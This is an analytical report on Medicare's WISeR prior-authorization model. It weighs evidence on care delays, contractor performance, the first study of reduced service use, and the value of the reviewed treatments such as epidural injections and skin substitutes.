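Vinay Rathi of Ohio State University led a JAMA commentary on WISeR with coauthors there, at Yale and at the University of California San Francisco. In the Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, Rathi said that the model has promise for "meaningful savings", but that it was unusual for CMS not to ask for public feedback before settling the design. He and his coauthors feared that AI could produce more denials than Medicare's appeals system can handle, and that biased software could put vulnerable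 patients at a disadvantage. Rathi wanted a strong monitoring plan to protect patients.

By December 2025 the Surgical Coalition was writing about how to run the model rather than whether to start it. Like the hospitals, it asked for a flat fee and six months without denials. It also wanted an independent evaluator, a board-certified doctor in the same specialty to review refusals, and a way to take services off the list once doctors had shown they followed the rules.

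### What CMS changed

CMS has adopted some of the smaller proposals and left the basic design alone:

| Requested change | CMS's response |
| --- | --- |
| Start later | No, though it postponed two of the services |
| Invite public comment before settling the design | No |
| Make participation voluntary | No; doctors choose only whether the review comes before or after treatment |
| Begin with a period without denials | Apparently not; early figures from Texas include refusals |
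| Pay the contractors a flat fee | No; they receive a share of averted spending |
| Allow appeals before treatment | No; doctors can resubmit a request, but a formal appeal requires a denied claim |
| Have specialists review refusals | Partly; a clinician with expertise in the condition takes part in peer-to-peer calls |
| Use insurers' new data standard | Apparently not; the May 2026 guide lists fax, mail, web portals and Medicare's own document system |
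| Exempt doctors with good records | Yes, from July 2026 |

The hospitals' letter objected to paying contractors a share of 10 to 20 percent, which the hospitals understood CMS to be planning. The rate in the contractors' guide is 25 percent before adjustments, which is even further from what the hospitals wanted.

The surgeons credited doctors' feedback for the removal of deep brain stimulation from the list, although CMS has only postponed it.

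The gold-card exemptions are the most useful concession so far. The Texas contractor kept the standard 90 percent approval threshold, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR to Roll Out Gold-Card Program for Texas Physicians July 6*, and the association's immediate past president hoped the program would "decrease the hassle". Washington's contractor, Virtix Health, announced in its *July WISeR Updates* (2026) that the program was live for providers with an average approval rate of 80 percent or more.

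It is unclear how many doctors will benefit. The National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) predicted that many would miss the 90 percent mark, because early figures showed that the Texas contractor approved only 62 percent of requests the first time. That rate is an average, and doctors who prepare their records well may do much better.

The American Podiatric Medical Association, which had asked for the exemptions, welcomed the Texas program in *CMS WISeR Model Introduces Gold Carding Exemptions in Texas* (2026) but said in the same announcement that it still opposed the model.

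### Whether CMS can correct harm while the test runs

A test can hurt people before anyone has measured its effects. If CMS later fixes the process, that won't make up for the weeks a patient has already waited for an injection.

CMS responds that it monitors the contractors and can step in. According to the Surgical Coalition's summary of the plans, CMS will audit decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, lower the pay of contractors that perform poorly and possibly remove those that are often wrong. It will track emergency visits, hospitalizations, deaths and patients' use of other treatments. It has promised corrective action against contractors that miss their deadlines. If a doctor wins an appeal, the contractor loses its payment for that refusal.

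Defenders can add that CMS has already fixed some problems during the first year, such as by letting contractors approve part of a request. They can also point out that if the test stopped, some patients would again receive operations that do them no good.

This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody is in charge, but it is less reassuring about whether CMS would notice harm in time. The surgeons complained that CMS had not said what counts as an inaccurate decision or how many such errors would get a contractor removed. The financial penalty is also mild, since the worst quality score reduces a contractor's payments by only 10 percent.

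CMS's measures would also detect some harms better than others. Hospital and death records would probably show a dangerous delay, but they could easily miss a patient who spends a month in pain at home, which is a more likely result of delaying a steroid injection. Surveys of patients and doctors have a better chance of catching that. CMS plans to use them but has left open whether it or the contractors will run them. The surgeons wanted CMS to write one standard questionnaire for all six states so that the contractors would not choose the questions about their own work.

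## Does WISeR delay care?

WISeR delayed treatment for some patients in the first months of 2026. Hospitals and doctors reported waits of several weeks, and CMS's own records show that contractors fell behind. It is much less clear how many patients waited, or whether the waits are shorter now.

Delay is hard to assess partly because people measure it over different periods. CMS and the contractors usually count the days between receiving a request and deciding it. Hospitals may count until they have an approval they can use, or until the patient has the procedure. A contractor can meet its three-day limit while a patient waits a month, for example if it refuses the first request and the doctor has to try again.

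### The survey of Washington hospitals

The best-known figures come from a Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals, dated April 17. It found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. Cantwell published the results in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* on April 22, the day Health Secretary Kennedy testified before the Senate Finance Committee.

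Cantwell described the four-to-eight-week figures in two ways. In the text, she wrote that hospitals were waiting that long for approval, but her table gives the same figures as the time to complete the procedure. The table makes more sense because most of these services needed no approval from Medicare before 2026, so there was no earlier two-week approval time to compare with. In her letter to Kennedy the next day, Cantwell (2026) also referred to completed procedures, though Healthcare Dive and Hanson both reported the figures as waits for approval. If the table is right, patients were waiting an extra two to six weeks for treatment. Some of that delay was probably due to rescheduling, since the hospitals said they often had to move appointments several times.

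Cantwell also published figures from the University of Washington's medical system. Its doctors waited an average of 15 to 20 days for an answer, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for epidural steroid injections. The system gave the same 15 to 20 days for urgent and routine requests, so marking a request as urgent apparently did not help. Her comparison figures are harder to accept. She listed approval times before WISeR of one day for urgent requests and three days for routine ones, which match the deadlines she attributed to CMS and may be targets rather than past performance. (CMS actually allows two days for urgent requests.)

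The hospitals and Cantwell both had an interest in these figures. Hospitals do the extra paperwork and lose money when Medicare refuses to pay, and Cantwell was already trying to overturn the model. She did not explain how the association chose the 16 hospitals, how many patients the hospitals counted, or whether the waits came from records or estimates. The survey is good evidence that waits at these hospitals grew substantially, but it doesn't reliably show exactly how much, and it covers only one of the six states.

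A CMS spokesperson cited the slower route through the claims administrators in a comment to Healthcare Dive, but that route should add a few days at most, which is not enough to explain 15 to 20 days.

Other reports from the same period also describe delays. The Washington State Medical Association told CMS about long authorization times and approved claims that went unpaid (WSMA, 2026). RISE's *New report* summarized an analysis by WP Intelligence, a Washington Post service, that found delays in all six states.

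### What CMS's records show about the launch

The records the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained are more useful, because most of them were written by people running the model rather than people trying to end it. EFF asked CMS for documents on January 29 (EFF, *FOIA Request*, 2026) and sued in federal court in San Francisco on March 25 (EFF, *Complaint*, 2026). It published about 1,000 pages on September 8 (Cohen, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, 2026) and more than 800 more on October 27 (Cohen and Guariglia, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, 2026).

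EFF opposes the way CMS is using AI in WISeR, and its articles pick out the worst findings. But it posted the documents, so readers can check the articles against them. According to EFF, more than 300 pages are status reports that the claims administrators emailed to CMS, with data on how many requests came in and how quickly the contractors answered.

In those reports, one request had gone unanswered for 83 days, but this extreme case is a poor measure of the usual wait. January data for two contractors are more informative. Both contractors missed the 72-hour limit on what EFF called a significant number of requests.

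The records also help explain why. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, warned CMS that its software was not fully tested and would lack some functions. The company blamed changing requirements, unclear lines of authority and too little time to test the system with doctors' offices. It planned to approve every prior authorization request automatically until the software was ready. Because CMS had decided not to postpone the start, Innovaccer wrote, "auto-affirming is the only path available". In April, the company still had not finished some features.

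Ohio providers who filled in a feedback form in March described long waits, although automatic approval should have been fast. One had been waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number and had canceled operations. Another had watched three patients cry at the bedside while they waited to hear about treatment for spinal fractures. People with complaints are more likely to fill in such a form, so the answers do not show how common these waits were. If Innovaccer was still approving every request, the delays would have come entirely from handling the requests, not from medical review.

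Others besides Innovaccer felt rushed. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, told Tahir the rollout had been "aggressive". Todd Baker, who recently stepped down as head of the Ohio State Medical Association, said the federal government had moved faster than normal.

### CMS's letters to four contractors

Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about their performance. Hanson reported on the letters and replies, which were part of EFF's October release:

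| Contractor | CMS's complaint | The company's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6: 459 cases had no decision letter, some after 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20: the portal, due on January 5 and then on February 5, had missed the second date too | No written reply in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27: it had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | It had joined about a month late, the problems were technical, and it was meeting its deadlines as of February 28 |
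| Virtix Health, Washington | March 17: providers had complained, and some decision letters were blank or incomplete | No written reply in the release |

CMS demanded a plan from Innovaccer to fix its problems and threatened to withhold its payments.

These letters are probably the strongest evidence of early delays, because CMS wanted the model to succeed and had no reason to exaggerate its failures. They also support the defenders' claim that CMS was watching the contractors. But CMS wrote them after the backlogs had formed, and by the time it wrote to Genzeon, some patients had waited more than three weeks.

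Zyter also told CMS that its problems "did not affect the clinical review process". Even if that was true, patients' care could have been delayed, because a doctor who never receives the decision doesn't know that she can go ahead. Zyter had not fixed everything by the end of February. Tahir reported that in April one of its executives acknowledged a large backlog in payments going back to January.

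The letters cover only the first quarter and, as Hanson pointed out, do not show what happened to individual patients. The release includes no such letters to Humata Health in Oklahoma or Cohere Health in Texas. That may mean these two companies performed better, although doctors and patients in Oklahoma also complained.

### Patients who waited

The dates in Michael Edgerly's case, which Cantwell published with the survey, show which steps took the most time. Edgerly is 78, lives in Cle Elum, Washington, and has scoliosis and degenerative joint disease. In February he saw a neurosurgeon for severe back pain, and his provider recommended an epidural steroid injection. Medicare had covered these injections for him before without long delays.

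He was denied approval for the injection on March 4. He could not drive or leave the house, and he and his wife, Carel, canceled an anniversary cruise. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but could not do so while his provider challenged the denial. Approval came on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. He had the injection and can walk again.

Counting back from March 30 suggests that his provider must have sent the request by about February 9. The first answer therefore took at least three weeks, although the limit was three days, and reversing it took almost four more weeks. Cantwell called the second stage an appeal, but it was probably a resubmission, since the patient had not yet had the treatment.

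If the contractor had answered both requests on time, Edgerly might have avoided most of the seven-week wait, depending on how quickly his doctor's office could send better records. But he would still have waited longer than he would have before 2026, for an injection that the contractor eventually approved. Cantwell didn't say why the contractor refused the first request, so we can't tell whether the reviewer made a mistake or the records were incomplete.

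Cantwell told Kennedy that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle, used to walk up to six miles a day and could now barely manage 100 yards. His doctor recommended a minimally invasive operation for spinal stenosis. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* reports that the contractor refused one part of the plan, an epidural steroid injection, three times. The operation itself is one of two services for which CMS has postponed the prior authorization requirement. By April Magnuson was taking oxycodone, an opioid, every day.

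Bill Curry, who raises cattle in rural Oklahoma, had a shorter delay but had to make an extra trip. For several years he has driven two and a half hours each way to Oklahoma City every quarter for an epidural. In February his clinic unexpectedly told him that he needed approval, Tahir reported. He went home and came back about a month later for the injection, which doubled his driving to ten hours. The clinic then asked him to return a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, which he hasn't done. It had never asked for this before and probably wanted the score that a repeat injection requires.

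Dorota Gribbin, a rehabilitation doctor in New Jersey, told Tahir that one of her patients had gone to the hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived. If that happened often, delays would reduce the model's savings as well as hurt patients.

Reporters or critics of the model chose all these cases, so we can't use them to estimate how many people had similar waits. But the cases do show that delaying even a non-emergency service can cause serious harm.

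### Whether the waits got shorter

The contractors probably decide requests faster than they did in January. The clearest figures come from Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, which reports that the company's average decision time peaked at 8.97 days in the first weeks and fell to 0.51 days by the eleventh week, in the second half of March. CMS told House Democrats that contractors took between less than a day and about three days, an answer they quoted in a June 22 letter to Oz (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

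These numbers are hard to square with the ones from Washington hospitals a month after Virtix's eleventh week:

| Source | What it measured | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtix Health, mid to late March | Average time for the contractor to decide | 0.51 days |
| CMS, quoted in June | Time for contractors to decide | Less than a day to about three days |
| University of Washington, April 20 | Average time for doctors to get a response | 15 to 20 days |
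| Washington hospitals, April 17 | Probably time until the procedure | 4 to 8 weeks |

Both sides could be right. The hospitals may have averaged all their cases since January, including the worst weeks. They may also have counted requests they had to resend after Virtix refused or dismissed them. An average of half a day can also include a few very long waits.

But after Virtix approves a request, Noridian, the claims administrator, has to issue a tracking number, which Virtix says takes another 48 to 72 hours. Virtix's figures don't include this step, and House Democrats complained that CMS's figures didn't either.

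In practice the number could take much longer. Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice* records questions from Washington providers at a webinar the company held on May 27. One group said that some of its approved requests had been waiting for numbers since March. When its staff called Virtix, the company sent them to Noridian, which sent them back to Virtix. Another participant had waited two weeks or more. Virtix replied that many of these requests carried the wrong identification number for the hospital, and that the problem had eased once providers corrected it. It also said that it was sending Noridian a weekly list of stuck cases, and that Noridian's error messages were not always accurate.

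A missing number does not have to delay treatment. Virtix told providers that they could go ahead from the date of the approval letter, although Tahir described the number as what allows a clinician to schedule the procedure. CMS had told contractors to send decisions before the numbers were ready so that treatment would not have to wait. But a practice that goes ahead without the number must either hold its claim until the number arrives or submit the claim without it and go through pre-payment review. A cautious practice may prefer to wait for the number before treating the patient, so a billing problem can still delay care.

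Some other complaints are only about payment. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, said he was waiting six to eight weeks for money that should arrive within 15 days. Jerry Sobel, a pain doctor near Phoenix, said in May that Medicare had not paid him for nine epidurals. Those patients had already been treated, so these cases should be counted separately from delays in care. Payment problems could still affect later patients if doctors stop offering the services.

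There is little evidence from after May. The Seattle Times' *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (2026) reported in late June that Washington patients had struggled with delays and refusals for months. Virtix Health's *August WISeR Updates* still told providers how to get help with tracking number errors.

In an August 11 update in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), Innovaccer said it had logged 45,000 cases since May, far more than it had expected, and was still waiting for medical records on about 15 percent of its cases. It was also getting 80 to 100 calls and messages every weekday, 70 percent of which were requests for an update on a case, or roughly one such request for every ten new cases. This suggests that many offices still had trouble finding out where their cases stood. Innovaccer gave no decision times, however, so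 the waits may have been short.

DelBene and her colleagues asked CMS to provide waiting times for each state by July 15, which would settle much of this question. They wanted the average, median and spread of the time from the request to the decision and from the decision to the tracking number. It is unclear whether CMS answered. The figures would still leave out the time a doctor's office spends preparing a request. A better test would compare how long patients waited between the office visit and the procedure in the six WISeR states and in the comparison states, before and after January 2026. CMS has the claims data to attempt this.

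### Added staff and paperwork

Hospitals in the Washington survey said they had hired staff and added hours to deal with the reviews. Cantwell published no totals, so the cost is unknown. At the May webinar, a manager at a large hospital clinic mentioned a team of more than 30 people working on prior authorization, though they presumably handled requests to private insurers too.

Some of this work came from bad software. At first, only the employee who submitted a request could see its status in Virtix's portal. Her colleagues could not check the case while she was on vacation, and it could become inaccessible if she left the job. Virtix had added a way to share cases by the time it published its answers from the webinar. Providers also complained that they had to reenter everything after a refusal. According to Virtix Health, the portal began filling in the old details in July, but by then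 doctors' offices had been doing the extra work for half a year.

Other tasks are harder to remove, such as collecting the records, checking them against the coverage rules and answering the contractor's questions. If the contractor refuses a request, the doctor may also want to speak to a reviewer. House Democrats wrote that providers could spend up to 90 minutes on the phone to schedule that conversation, and that it then took place a week or more later.

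The exemptions should reduce the work for some doctors with good records. But Innovaccer told Ohio doctors that it was preparing to start exemptions in early 2027, at least six months after CMS's July date. Ohio doctors who would already qualify elsewhere will have to keep sending requests until then.

### Which delays would justify repeal

Kennedy told Cantwell in April that waits of several weeks were unacceptable and that there were "probably kinks in the system". Most of the documented delays fit his description of kinks. The missing letters, late portal and lost tracking numbers arose because CMS started the model before the companies were ready, and waiting could have prevented many of them. These problems were good reasons to postpone the January launch or pause the model in February, but they are a weaker reason to end it now, because at least some have been fixed and repeal would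 not undo past delays.

That would change if the long waits continued through the first year. A three-day limit doesn't protect patients if contractors repeatedly miss it, and at some point it becomes reasonable to conclude that CMS can't run the model properly. There is too little evidence from the second half of 2026 to say whether that point has come.

The delays that would remain even if the review process worked properly are a better argument for repeal, though they may be small for patients whose requests the contractor approves the first time. If Virtix decides in half a day and Noridian takes three more days, the review fits easily within the two weeks that Washington patients already waited for a procedure. A doctor who sends the request on the day of the visit might not have to reschedule the procedure. But Curry lives so far from his clinic that one extra visit takes him five hours.

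Even if every company meets its deadlines, patients whom the contractor refuses and later approves have to wait while their doctor finds better records or arranges a call. If the low first-time approval rate in Texas is typical, these delays are not rare. For a patient in severe pain, waiting two or three extra weeks is a real harm. Whether that harm justifies repeal depends on how many refused requests were for care that patients needed and how much useless or harmful treatment the reviews prevented.

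The poor launch is also a strong argument against expanding the model quickly. A new state would probably need a contractor that had never worked with its claims administrator, so the same problems could return. In a June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained, CMS also listed air ambulances and cancer treatment among the services it might add in later years, and noted that some additions would need more urgent reviews. Abe Sutton of the Innovation Center told Tahir that CMS was not currently considering changes to the list. If CMS does add such services, a backlog like Genzeon's in February could endanger patients as well as cause them pain.

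## Does WISeR prevent wasteful care or needed care?

Patients in the six states probably received fewer of the reviewed treatments in the first half of 2026 than they would have without WISeR. Researchers do not yet know how much of the care they missed would have helped. That share may differ by service, since some treatments on the list help many patients and others help few.

### The first study of the model's effects

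Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of WISeR's effects in JAMA on October 26, 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a collection of electronic health records that, according to Epic Research, covers over 300 million patient records from about 1,800 hospitals and 42,000 clinics that use software from the company Epic.

The researchers compared traditional Medicare patients' monthly use of the targeted services in the six WISeR states with use in all the other states and the District of Columbia, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The comparison covered 2024 and 2025, before the reviews began, and the first six months of 2026.

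Epidural steroid injections, the most common service on the list, fell 15 percent compared with the trend elsewhere. The other targeted services, measured together, fell about 20 percent. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, supported the research, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

Cosmos leaves out clinics that use other companies' software, so the real drop may have been larger or smaller than 15 percent, depending on whether independent pain clinics cut back more or less than large hospital systems did.

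### How the comparison works

The number of injections might have changed after January 2026 even without WISeR, so the researchers used the other states to estimate what it would have been.

In the raw changes that Levin-Scherz reproduced from the study, injections fell by 7 percent in the six WISeR states and rose by 14 percent elsewhere. If the WISeR states had followed the trend elsewhere, doctors there would have given 1,140 injections for every 1,000 they gave before. They gave 930, about 18 percent fewer.

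This simple calculation gives a slightly larger drop than the published 15 percent, probably because the researchers analyzed use month by month. The same arithmetic works for the other two groups of services in the study:

| Services | Change in WISeR states | Change in other states | Gap from the expected number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | 18% lower |
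| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | 19% lower |
| Services planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% | 7% lower, not statistically significant |

Most of the gap in injections arises because their use grew by 14 percent elsewhere but did not grow in the WISeR states. The result depends on the assumption that injections in Ohio or Texas would have grown as much without WISeR. This assumption matters less for the other targeted services, because their use fell steeply in the WISeR states and only slightly elsewhere.

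Levin-Scherz also wrote that the raw counts include patients outside Medicare, which conflicts with the University of Minnesota's description. If he is right, the drop among traditional Medicare patients was probably larger than the study found, because WISeR applies only to them.

### The services that CMS planned to review but didn't

The study needed a way to check whether something other than WISeR had reduced care in the six states. For example, a shortage of surgeons or a bad winter might have led to fewer procedures of every kind.

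CMS accidentally created a useful test when it announced reviews for deep brain stimulation and a minimally invasive operation for spinal stenosis, then postponed both. In *Medicare Program; Delayed Implementation of Certain Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2026), published in April, the agency said it needed more time for "operational readiness". CMS had picked these services for the same reasons as the others, but doctors could still provide them without a review. If a general decline in procedures had caused the drop, use of these two services should have fallen too.

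The comparison services showed no statistically significant change, which supports the conclusion that WISeR caused most of the drop in the reviewed services. But in the raw figures, the comparison services were 7 percent below the expected number. That may be chance, particularly if the procedures are uncommon. If it reflects a real decline across all services, it could explain more than a third of the gap for injections.

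Deep brain stimulation also differs greatly from a steroid injection. It treats tremor and Parkinson's disease, so its use would not reflect a change that affected only pain clinics. The spinal operation is a closer match, but some doctors may have avoided it because they thought it still needed approval.

### Why the drop got smaller

WISeR's effect on injections weakened quickly. The number of injections was about 21 percent below expected in the first quarter of 2026 and about 9 percent below in the second. The other targeted services recovered much less, from 21 percent below expected to 18 percent below.

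The University of Minnesota gives two possible reasons: the companies and doctors' offices sorted out early problems, or doctors learned what the reviewers wanted to see. A third possibility is that some patients whose treatment was delayed in February had it in April or May.

Injections that were only delayed from the first quarter to the second should not affect the six-month result much, because each one lowers the first-quarter count and raises the second-quarter count by the same amount. The average drop of 15 percent therefore probably reflects injections that patients never received or were still waiting for at the end of June.

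Barnett said the early results suggest that doctors "may be adapting rapidly to the new system". He questioned whether the extra work is worthwhile if it makes little difference to who gets care. That is a serious possibility for injections, where the drop shrank by more than half within three months. If it keeps shrinking, Medicare will have added a lot of paperwork to prevent a small number of treatments. This concern seems weaker for the other services, which were still 18 percent below the expected number in the second quarter.

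But if the number of injections returned to its old level, that would not prove that the reviews had failed. Doctors might be giving injections to patients who fit Medicare's rules better than last year's patients did, or they might be treating the same patients and writing better notes, and the number of injections would be the same either way.

### Why the study cannot say whether patients needed the care

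Neprash said the "key question we can’t yet answer" is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Suppose that, without WISeR, doctors would have given 1,000 injections, and that they actually gave 850. The 150 missing patients could include:

- someone who had never tried exercise or medication, as Medicare's rules require
- someone who met every rule but whose doctor had not recorded a pain score
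- someone who got better while waiting
- someone who gave up after the first refusal and is still in pain
- someone whose doctor stopped offering injections because of the paperwork

The study counts each of the three patients as one fewer injection. The reviews worked as CMS intended for the first patient but failed the second. The third may have avoided an unnecessary injection, but spent weeks in pain first.

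Refusals probably account for only part of the drop. The Texas contractor initially approved 62 percent of requests, yet injections across the six states were only 9 percent below the expected number by the second quarter. Texas may be unusual, but the difference suggests that many patients got their treatment after a refusal. Other patients may have lost care because their doctors never requested approval.

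Researchers would need medical charts to tell whether WISeR prevented wasteful care or needed care. Independent doctors could review a sample of charts without knowing what the contractor had decided, and judge whether each patient met Medicare's rules and was likely to benefit. Researchers could then check whether the patients who went without treatment had more pain or took more opioids. Neprash and Barnett recommend further research on whether patients receive appropriate care and how they fare.

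The average could also hide differences between patients. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, warned that badly used prior authorization can create inequities that are hard to see. A small rural practice may be unable to assign staff to correct a refused request, as a large hospital can, so its patients could lose more care even if they need it just as much.

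### How well epidural steroid injections work

Injections make up much of the care under review, so their medical value is especially important. Carmel Armon of Loma Linda University and colleagues published a review of research on epidural steroid injections in the journal *Neurology* in February 2025, according to HealthDay's *Epidural Steroid Injections Reviewed for Radicular Pain, Spinal Stenosis* (2025). The review covered spinal stenosis and radiculopathy, in which a damaged or squeezed nerve root causes pain.

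Practical Neurology's *A New Systematic Review Summarizes the Efficacy of Epidural Spinal Injections* (2025) reported that epidural injections for radiculopathy modestly reduce pain and disability in the short term. For stenosis, the review found only a possible short-term reduction in disability. Some patients with either condition may also have less disability in the long term, but the evidence for that is weaker.

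Both sides can cite these findings. HMP Global Learning Network's *Reducing Reliance on Epidural Steroid Injections Through Evidence-Based De-Implementation* reports that other researchers want doctors to use the injections less because of their risks and limited long-term benefit. Those researchers also want to change how insurers pay for back pain treatment and give patients better access to more effective therapies. WISeR reviews the injections but doesn't improve access to physical therapy.

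A modest, temporary benefit can still matter to someone in severe pain. According to the Congressional Record, Murray told the Senate about Joanne, a Medicare patient from Quilcene, Washington. An MRI showed a herniated disc pressing on her sciatic nerve, and her doctor prescribed an epidural injection. She waited six weeks for approval. The evidence for these injections is best for conditions like hers, but because the benefit is mainly short-term, a long wait can use up much of the time when the injection would have helped most.

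Medicare's rules for these injections match the evidence in some respects. They limit the number of sessions and, in most cases, require doctors to try noninvasive treatment first. But they cover some patients with stenosis, for whom the benefit is less certain, so a contractor that applied the rules perfectly would still approve some injections that did little good.

The rules can also exclude patients who benefit. A woman whose pain fell by 40 percent for two months after an injection might reasonably want another, but she would normally fall short of the 50 percent improvement for three months that Medicare requires. CMS allows a second attempt after 14 days if the first injection underperforms, but the doctor has to change the technique, location or medication and explain why.

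Approval or refusal under these rules therefore doesn't prove whether an injection would work. The evidence supports some limits on injections, but it doesn't suggest that most of the injections patients went without were worthless.

### A clearer case: knee arthroscopy

In knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, a surgeon works through small cuts to wash out the joint or trim damaged tissue. Under CMS's guide for providers, the patient must have early or less severe arthritis and symptoms "other than pain alone", such as a knee that catches or locks. The records must also include evidence such as standing X-rays or an MRI.

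The requirement separates patients whose knees catch from those whose knees only hurt. If a piece of tissue makes the knee catch, a surgeon may be able to smooth or remove it. Medicare does not accept the operation as a treatment for pain alone, so refusing it in those cases spares the patient an operation that Medicare considers unjustified and saves Medicare money. But a review can still wrongly refuse the operation if the patient's knee locks and the surgeon forgot to record it.

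The argument is stronger for reviewing knee arthroscopy than for reviewing injections, but the possible gain is smaller. Even if WISeR prevented the six states' entire share of the roughly 3,400 knee arthroscopies that the Lown Institute counted as overuse in four years, a small percentage drop in injections would prevent far more procedures.

### Why spending on skin substitutes grew

Skin substitutes are the best example of waste on the WISeR list, and Crapo relied on them in the July debate. He said Medicare spending on them rose from $256 million in 2019 to about $10 billion in 2024. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* gives about the same total for 2024 but $509.6 million for 2019, perhaps because its figure includes more products or places of care. Spending grew about twentyfold by KFF's figures and about fortyfold by Crapo's.

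Medicare spending on skin substitutes was still growing when CMS prepared to launch WISeR. It reached $12.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to NAACOS's *Skin Substitute Costs and Spending Drive Massive Medicare Bill* (2026). NAACOS represents accountable care organizations, groups of doctors and hospitals that can earn money by holding down Medicare spending.

Higher prices caused most of the increase in spending. According to KFF, the average price per service rose about ninefold, from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Spending rose about twentyfold, so the number of services must have roughly doubled.

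Medicare's payment method encouraged this. Outside hospitals and similar institutions, Medicare paid 106 percent of a product's average sales price, according to the HHS inspector general's report *Medicare Part B Payment Trends for Skin Substitutes Raise Major Concerns*. A doctor who bought the product at the average price kept the extra 6 percent, so a more expensive product earned the doctor more. In 2023, CMS made it simpler for manufacturers to get billing codes, and many new, costly products appeared, according to *Reining in Medicare Spending on Skin Substitutes*.

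The medical evidence for skin substitutes did not justify their cost. Healthcare Innovation's *Medicare Limits Spending on Skin Substitute Bandages* (2025) described them as costly and unproven, and cited a New York Times report that Medicare spent more on them in 2024 than on ambulance rides or anesthesia.

### Whether a lower price solved the problem

In July 2025 CMS proposed to pay a flat $125.38 per square centimeter for skin substitutes instead of basing payment on each product's price, according to RISE's *Medicare skin substitute spending could hit $15.4B in 2025*. By then the median product had an average sales price of about $403 per square centimeter. For a 20-square-centimeter piece, Medicare would have paid about $8,500 under the old method and about $2,500 under the proposed one. NAACOS estimated that the proposal could save $9.4 billion if it took effect in January 2026.

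Wyden was right that price was the main problem, and CMS has since lowered its payment rates for skin substitutes. A WISeR contractor checks whether a patient's wound qualifies for a skin substitute, but approval doesn't make the product any cheaper.

Reviews could still reduce the number of patients who receive the products without needing them. The Health Care Cost Institute's *High Medicare Spending on Skin Substitutes Is the Result of Higher Prices* reports that almost six times as many people in Medicare Part B as in Medicare Advantage received skin substitutes from July to September 2024, although the two groups were clinically similar. Medicare Advantage plans also paid about half as much per unit. Their use of prior authorization may explain part of the difference in the number of patients, which would support Crapo's argument. But the comparison doesn't show how many people in Medicare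 Advantage went without a treatment they needed, or how much the higher price influenced doctors in traditional Medicare.

#### Wyden's figure for Washington

Wyden's figure of less than 1 percent comes from a state where WISeR has never reviewed skin substitutes. New local coverage determinations would have set nationwide rules for skin substitutes from January 1, 2026, but CMS withdrew them on December 24, 2025. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Part B MACs Withdraw Skin Substitute LCDs* explains that some regions still had older rules. Washington's claims administrator had none, according to WoundReference.

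Wyden's figure may come from claims in earlier years. Even so, a share of services is very different from a share of spending. If 99 of 100 reviewed services were steroid injection sessions at $160 each and one was a skin substitute at the 2024 average of $21,200, the skin substitute would account for more than half the spending.

Skin substitutes accounted for 83 percent of the $12.3 billion that Medicare spent nationally on WISeR services in 2024, so Wyden's figure doesn't refute Crapo's claim that they were a major source of waste.

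#### What is left to save

National spending figures pose a different problem for WISeR's defenders. Medicare spent about $2 billion on WISeR services other than skin substitutes in 2024, roughly the same as in 2019, so those services as a group did not show the rapid growth that Crapo described.

If WISeR covered every state and cut that $2 billion by 20 percent, Medicare would save about $400 million a year before paying the contractors. NAACOS's estimate of the savings from the price cut is more than 20 times as large. The savings from reviews would still be worthwhile if the care they stopped was wasteful, but they are too small to justify stopping much care that patients need.

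The price cut also makes WISeR's effect harder to measure, because CMS planned the lower rates for January 2026, the month the model began. The cut was national, so comparing the six states with the others should remove most of its effect. But the cut could have reduced use more in states where doctors had relied most heavily on the expensive products. If the study's group of other targeted services included many skin substitutes, the price cut might explain part of the 20 percent drop.

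### The ambulance program

Medicare's program for repeated nonemergency ambulance rides is the closest CMS has come to a successful trial of prior authorization. The program's evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospitalizations or deaths, which is good evidence that Medicare can sometimes review a service in advance without causing serious medical harm.

Those measures are better at detecting harm from refused ambulance rides than from refused pain treatment. Some patients use the rides to reach regular treatment such as dialysis. If a refusal made them miss it, they could quickly become ill enough to need a hospital, which the evaluation would probably detect. A patient refused a steroid injection may spend two months barely able to walk without ever going to an emergency room.

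A patient who loses an ambulance ride may also find another way to the same appointment, such as a relative's car or a wheelchair van. A patient who is denied an injection or a nerve stimulator is left with a different treatment, which may work less well, or none. The ambulance results therefore make it less likely that WISeR is causing many deaths or hospital stays, but they provide little evidence about pain or disability.

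### Reversed denials in Medicare Advantage

Critics of WISeR point to Medicare Advantage, where most appeals of denials succeed. According to figures Wyden gave the Senate, about 400,000 of the roughly 4 million denials in 2024 were appealed, and about 320,000 of those were overturned.

Between 8 and 98 percent of all denials were wrong. The share is 8 percent if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, and 98 percent if every one of them was wrong. The appeal results alone cannot narrow this range much.

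A reversal does not always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have sent a missing scan with the appeal, for example. But the patient still waited for care that the plan ended up covering, so the 320,000 reversals show that prior authorization often delays treatment that meets the rules.

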